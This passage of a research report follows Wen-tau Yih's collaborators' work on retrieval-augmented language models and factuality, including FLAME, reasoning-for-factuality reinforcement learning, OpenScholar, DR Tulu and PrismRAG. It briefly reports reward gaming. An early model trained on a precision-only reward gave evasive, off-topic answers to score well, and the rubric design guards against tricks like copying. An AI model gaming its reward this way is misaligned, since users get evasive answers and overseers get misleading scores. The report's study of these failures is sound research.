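As an invented example, suppose LLaMA gives "Two" a score of 2.0 and "Three" a score of 1.5 with the document, and scores of 3.0 and 0.5 without it. Ordinary decoding favours "Two". With α = 1, "Two" gets 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 and "Three" gets 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, so "Three" wins because the document raised its score.

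The paper's headline result is a 14.3% relative gain in factuality when LLaMA-30B summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The score from FactKB, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its article, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. On XSum, a dataset for one-sentence summaries, it rose from 47.7 to 66.4.

The largest relative gains came when the document contradicted what the model had learned. In the NQ-Swap test, a false answer replaces the real one in the document, and the model gets a point for repeating the false answer. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%.

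A user would want that if the document were a correct update. But it also means that a wrong or forged document would mislead the model more often, because the method can't judge whether the document is true. The choice of datastore and the quality of the retriever therefore matter more.

The method can also lower scores slightly when there is no conflict to resolve. The larger FLAN-T5 model, which had been trained on Natural Questions, fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the ordinary version of that test. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) refined the approach further.

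### FLAME

Xilun Chen and Yih also tried to make models more accurate without giving them documents at answer time. They started with the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers, usually written by people. They then train it to prefer the better of two answers, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO).

Lin and colleagues found that both steps can increase hallucination. In a pilot study, a small Llama 2 model's biographies had a FActScore of 39.1 without retrieval and 55.4 with it. After training on the more accurate, retrieval-aided biographies, the model scored 35.7 without retrieval, compared with 37.9 after training on its own unaided biographies. When the retrieval-aided biographies were used as the preferred answers in DPO, the score was 23.5. The model probably learned to make things up because it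 was trained to state facts it didn't have in its weights.

FLAME therefore treats factual requests separately. For these, it fine-tunes the model on the raw model's own answers instead of human ones. The DPO stage adds pairs of answers that an automatic fact-checker ranked by accuracy. For other requests, such as writing a story, FLAME uses the usual training.

FLAME raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's FActScore on biographies from 42.3 with standard training to 47.9. Errors fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, while correct facts rose slightly. On general requests, an automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the model was about as helpful as before. However, FLAME recovered only part of the accuracy lost in standard training. The raw model, given five example biographies in its prompt, scored 53.1, although it wrote fewer facts.

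### Learning to Reason for Factuality

By 2025 the leading models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher than those of comparable models that didn't reason first. The researchers suggest this is because training had focused on mathematics and code. Yih was again the last author, and Shao also took part.

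The team used reinforcement learning. For each question, a model writes four answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score measures only factual precision, a model can raise it by writing less or changing the subject. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

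To discourage this, the team designed a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

In the main experiment, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1. An evasive answer with all 20 claims supported would then score 20/21 = 0.95 if it lost the comparison. A relevant answer with 18 of 20 claims supported would score slightly more, 18/21 + 0.1 = 0.96, if it won.

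The team used VeriScore to count claims. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for this kind of training, so the team rewrote it to take under five seconds. The table gives averages over six test sets for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
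|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims rather than shortening answers, but some of the claims had little to do with the question, so the win rate fell. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. The main model is therefore rewarded only for precision and relevance, and the detail reward is optional.

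The main model's precision was 23.1 points higher than the original's. Training the same model with DPO gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%, so the new method's advantage was mostly that its answers stayed useful.

On FACTORY's hard set, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, which still leaves almost half of the claims without support. The evidence comes from one small model, and no people checked the results. Both training and the final test used VeriScore, so the model may have learned some of VeriScore's quirks. The team reduced that risk by running VeriScore with different language models for training and testing.

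### How often models guess in late 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its main test of factual recall in October. It removed questions that had become too easy, so the new results aren't comparable with older ones.

Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the lowest rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

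More accurate models don't necessarily guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the page, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) is 46. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong. That is roughly 70% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, which gives it the top net score of 54.

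Newer models had changed the accuracy ranking by mid-November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

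## How did the approach spread, and how much is owed to these collaborations?

The idea of giving language models documents to read spread through tutorials, a position paper and working systems. Yih took part in many of these, but his students and colleagues did some of the most visible work without him, and other laboratories were building similar models at the same time.

### Tutorials

Danqi Chen and Yih taught a tutorial on question answering in 2020, the year DPR appeared. Chen had already been first author of DrQA in 2017, which searched Wikipedia by keyword and used a neural network to find the answer in the results. DPR kept that two-part design but replaced the keyword search.

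By 2023 the subject had widened from question answering to language models in general. Asai, Min, Danqi Chen and Zexuan Zhong of Princeton taught a tutorial on retrieval-based language models at that year's ACL conference. Yih did not teach it, but he had published with three of the four who did. They cited roughly 60 works, and he had co-written five of them, including DPR, RAG, REPLUG and FActScore. The tutorial therefore presented the group's methods as one part of a much larger field. Asai later drew on it for the overview chapter of her dissertation.

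### The case for retrieval

Asai, Zhong and colleagues argued in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) that models with a datastore should replace ordinary language models. The seven authors came from the University of Washington, Princeton, Meta and Ai2, and Yih was listed last.

The three adjectives in the title refer to familiar benefits of retrieval: fewer factual errors, easy updates and sources a reader can check. According to the paper, changing the datastore can also adapt a model to a new field. Developers can delete a private or copyrighted document from the datastore, whereas such a document's influence on a model's weights is hard to trace and remove. A model can also be smaller if it doesn't have to memorise everything.

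In early 2024, however, few people used retrieval for anything except factual questions, and the paper gives three reasons. First, retrievers look for text that resembles the query, which is often not the text that helps with a reasoning problem. ReasonIR addressed this problem a year later. Second, the usual method pastes passages into the prompt of a model that wasn't trained with retrieval, so irrelevant text can worsen its output, and it may write things the passages don't support. Third, large datastores are expensive because searching billions of vectors can occupy hundreds of graphics processors.

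Asai and her co-authors wanted to connect the retriever and the model more closely. One existing design encodes passages in advance and feeds them into the model's inner layers, which requires altering the model and training it further. Another looks up which token followed similar stretches of text and mixes that evidence into the model's prediction, but it needs a stored vector for every token in the datastore.

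A year later, Asai described retrieval-augmented models as widely adopted and gave ChatGPT's search feature and Perplexity as examples. But it seems that mostly the simple version spread, in which a general-purpose model receives search results as text. Retrieval did become common, as the paper predicted. The systems described below all start from ordinary models, though, so they don't bear out the larger hope expressed in the paper that a new kind of model would replace them.

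Yih had made part of this case in a 2023 workshop talk, *Efficient & Scalable NLP through Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. He cited training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and $17 million for Google's PaLM, and asked whether an external store could replace "cramming knowledge into parameters". The advantages he listed (fewer parameters, traceable sources and easy updates) all reappear in the 2024 paper. He evidently held these views before the paper came out, though the talk doesn't show that they began with him. He credited the slides on REPLUG and a second system, RA-CM3, to the projects' first authors, Shi and Michihiro Yasunaga respectively.

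RA-CM3 applies retrieval to pictures. When asked to draw a Labrador on a bench, it first finds related captioned images and places them before the request in its input. Retrieval improved its score on a standard measure of image quality from 25.8 to 16.9 (lower is better).

Yih ended with what he called an aspirational goal, a model that fits on a single graphics processor and performs about as well as the largest ones because it can look things up. His results with RA-CM3 gave this mixed support, since retrieval helped at every size tested but larger models still did better, even when trained with the same amount of computation.

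### OpenScholar

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) applied retrieval to scientific literature. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

OpenScholar's datastore holds 45 million open-access papers, split into more than 230 million passages of up to 250 words. The tests used an earlier version that covered papers only up to January 2023. For each question, a dense retriever of the same general design as DPR picks 100 passages. The system also searches the Semantic Scholar paper index and the academic part of the web. A second model then ranks the passages, processing each one together with the question and giving some weight to how often other papers cite its source. For questions that need several papers, the ten best passages go to the language model.

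The model writes a draft and up to three comments on it. If a comment points to missing material, the system searches again before revising. Finally, the model checks whether the passages support each claim that needs a source and adds any missing citations.

Asai's team ran this process with GPT-4o and with a small Llama model they had trained on examples of it. The ranking step mattered most for the small model's citations, whose score on computer science questions fell from 47.9 to 28.2 out of 100 without it. Removing the comments and revisions hardly changed the small model's results but hurt those of the GPT-4o version.

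For the expert evaluation, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answered them with citations, taking 56 minutes on average. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those of three systems. No one judged answers to their own questions.

| System | Experts preferred the system's answer | Tie | Experts preferred the human answer |
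|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The widely quoted figure of 51%, which the University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* repeats for the *Nature* version, is for the small model. The judges mainly liked how much the answers covered. OpenScholar's answers were also at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have swayed the judges. To test this, the team shortened 50 answers from the GPT-4o version to about 333 words. Judges still preferred the short answers or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length ones.

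Length therefore probably doesn't explain the preferences. But the judges spent only about five minutes on each comparison, which is very little time to check a literature review's sources. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have focused more on the writing than on its accuracy. The preferences are better evidence that scientists found the answers useful than that the answers were correct.

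The separate count of invented citations gives a clearer result. On computer science questions, GPT-4o without retrieval cited an average of 5.7 papers per answer, of which 4.5 did not exist. In biomedicine, 95% of its citations were to invented papers. OpenScholar's small model invented none, because its citations point to passages it has retrieved.

A real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and 47.9 out of 100 is not a high score for citations. The measure is strict, because a sentence gets no credit for a citation in the sentence next to it. The GPT-4o tested dates from May 2024 and had no search tool, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's assistants.

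As with REPLUG, much of the benefit came from simply supplying documents. On the computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 45.0 for correctness by itself, 52.4 when given passages from the datastore, and 57.7 with the full OpenScholar process.

More than 30,000 people had used the public demonstration by the time of Asai's 2025 dissertation. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) traces the report-writing feature of Asta, its research assistant, to OpenScholar. *Medea*, a 2026 paper on an AI agent for finding medical treatments, describes a tool named OpenScholarReasoning that turns a set of papers into a report. The name suggests that the tool draws on OpenScholar, but it doesn't show how much of the system its developers reused.

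### DR Tulu

OpenScholar follows a largely fixed sequence of steps, but in *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan its own research. After each result, the model decides whether to think, search the web, open a page, search scientific papers or start writing. It can use its tools up to ten times before writing a report with citations.

The team started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate 16,000 examples of research written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning followed, using a list of grading criteria, called a rubric, to score the model's reports on each question. The score for a report y on question x is:

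S(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · J(r_k, y) / Σ_(k: w_k > 0) w_k

Here r_k is a criterion, w_k is its weight, and J is a language model's rating of how well the report meets it, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Suppose a report fully meets a criterion with weight 2, half meets one with weight 1, and copies its sources word for word, which has weight −1. Its score is (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

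A fixed rubric can miss important points, and a model may learn to exploit it, so the team let the rubric change during training. A language model first searched the web and wrote permanent criteria for each question. At every training step, it compared the new reports and added criteria to reward useful findings or penalize tricks such as copying. The program dropped any criterion on which all the reports scored the same, since it couldn't help distinguish them.

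The table gives results on four sets of research questions. ScholarQA-CS2 covers computer science papers, HealthBench covers medicine, and the other two are broader.

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitating GPT-5 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
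| DR Tulu, fully trained | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (open, 30 billion parameters) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

DR Tulu's average is slightly above that of OpenAI Deep Research, but its lead comes entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, and OpenAI's system did better on the other three benchmarks. ScholarQA-CS2 grew out of the benchmark that Asai's team made for OpenScholar, and it rewards citations, which DR Tulu was trained to produce. Citations also explain part of the gap with Tongyi, which gives none and scores zero for them on that test.

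DR Tulu scored 34 points higher than plain Qwen3-8B with search. Imitating GPT-5 accounted for 22 of those points, and reinforcement learning for about 12. In a separate comparison, letting the rubric change added up to 2 points over keeping it fixed, so the paper's main new idea helped, but only slightly.

The cost difference is much larger. Shao and colleagues estimate that DR Tulu costs about $0.002 per question on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's system. DR Tulu, with 8 billion parameters, also fits on one graphics processor, so for research reports it came close to the goal Yih had described in 2023.

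### PrismRAG and Meta's products

*PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) addressed a problem the position paper had raised, that nearly relevant passages mislead models. Twelve of the 13 authors worked at Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets and smart glasses, and Yih was the only one from FAIR.

They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 synthetic examples. Some paired a passage containing the answer with a near-copy in which another model had changed the names, places or dates. In the rest, the Llama model had to write a plan for answering the question and then follow the plan.

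The PrismRAG paper is evidence that Yih's work reached researchers close to Meta's products, though benchmark scores can't show whether the method reached the products. PrismRAG's score is the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of hallucinated ones. The average over 12 test sets rose from 78.4 to 83.8, but the score fell on two sets, from 83 to 71 on questions about financial reports and from 93 to 89 on questions that combine several facts. Eleven of the sets had only 100 questions each, and language models graded the answers.

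### Retrieval work without Yih

Asai worked on retrieval well before joining Meta in July 2022. For her first major conference paper, published in 2020, she worked with Hajishirzi and three other researchers to train a system that follows links between Wikipedia articles to find an answer. In her dissertation, Asai credits those three researchers with teaching her the fundamentals of research. In 2021 she and Hajishirzi helped build CORA, which answers questions in many languages.

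CORA's paper has "Cross-lingual Dense Passage Retrieval" in its title, so DPR had influenced Asai's work before Yih supervised her, as any published method can. This kind of influence is easier to document than mentorship, and all of DPR's authors deserve credit for it.

Yih also has no recorded contribution to two of the best-known papers in the dissertation. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) showed that even models with 175 billion parameters couldn't reliably recall obscure facts, and that retrieval helped when they couldn't. In Self-RAG, the model writes special markers that indicate whether it should search and whether a passage supports what it has written. Hajishirzi is an author of both papers.

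Of the 22 publications that Asai lists as sources for her dissertation, Hajishirzi co-wrote 13 and Yih four. Neither co-wrote a 2024 study on the list in which Shao, Asai, Shi, Min and others built a datastore of more than a trillion tokens, with Zettlemoyer and Koh as senior authors. OpenScholar followed that study's method for preparing passages. The students clearly had a strong source of ideas and guidance at the university.

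Google researchers were also working on retrieval and released REALM in February 2020, two months before DPR. REALM trained a retriever and a language model together, rewarding the retriever for finding text that helped the model fill in missing words. DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, used the inner-layer design described above and a datastore of over a trillion tokens, while most other datastores had a few billion. None of Yih's seven collaborators in this report's first table co-wrote either paper. Retrieval-augmented models would almost certainly have developed without the Meta collaborations, though perhaps with different standard methods and a different name. "RAG", the name of the 2020 system that Yih and Karpukhin helped write up, now commonly refers to any system that puts retrieved text into a prompt.

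### Who proposed what

Few of the participants have said where particular ideas came from. The clearest account is the contribution list in *OpenScholar*, which names Asai, then a student, as project leader and credits the project's conception to her, Yih, and two university professors, Koh and Hajishirzi. This is direct evidence that Yih helped shape the idea for this project. He is also listed as one of seven advisers, but not among the people who built the system, trained the models or designed the benchmark.

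According to the same paper, Asai did part of the work in a "UW-Meta AI Mentorship program", so the university and the company had a formal arrangement. Public accounts tend to leave Meta out. Ai2 and the University of Washington both credit OpenScholar to researchers at those two institutions, though the preprint lists Meta as an affiliation for Asai, Shao, Zettlemoyer and Yih. DR Tulu lists no author with a Meta affiliation and places Yih at the University of Washington. By then the collaboration no longer depended on students holding positions at Meta.

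Asai claims more broadly in her dissertation that she and her co-authors "pioneered" retrieval-augmented language models. She also writes that such models have a long history, citing DrQA, REALM and RAG. Her group did much to turn retrieval from a question-answering technique into a general one, but given those earlier systems, "pioneered" is too strong for the field as a whole.

### Yih's current research

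Yih now describes his focus as "multi-agent systems and memory for automated research". He wants groups of AI agents to propose ideas, run experiments, check the results and keep shared records so later attempts can build on earlier ones. He is particularly interested in recursive self-improvement, by which he means systems that learn from their experiments and get better at choosing and pursuing the next question.

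He presents this as a continuation of his work on retrieval and factuality, because an agent must find what it or others have already learned and ground its proposals in the scientific literature. He also still works on retrieval itself. In 2026 he shared a best paper award at KDD, a data science conference, for a benchmark that tests retrieval in conversations about photographs taken from the user's point of view.
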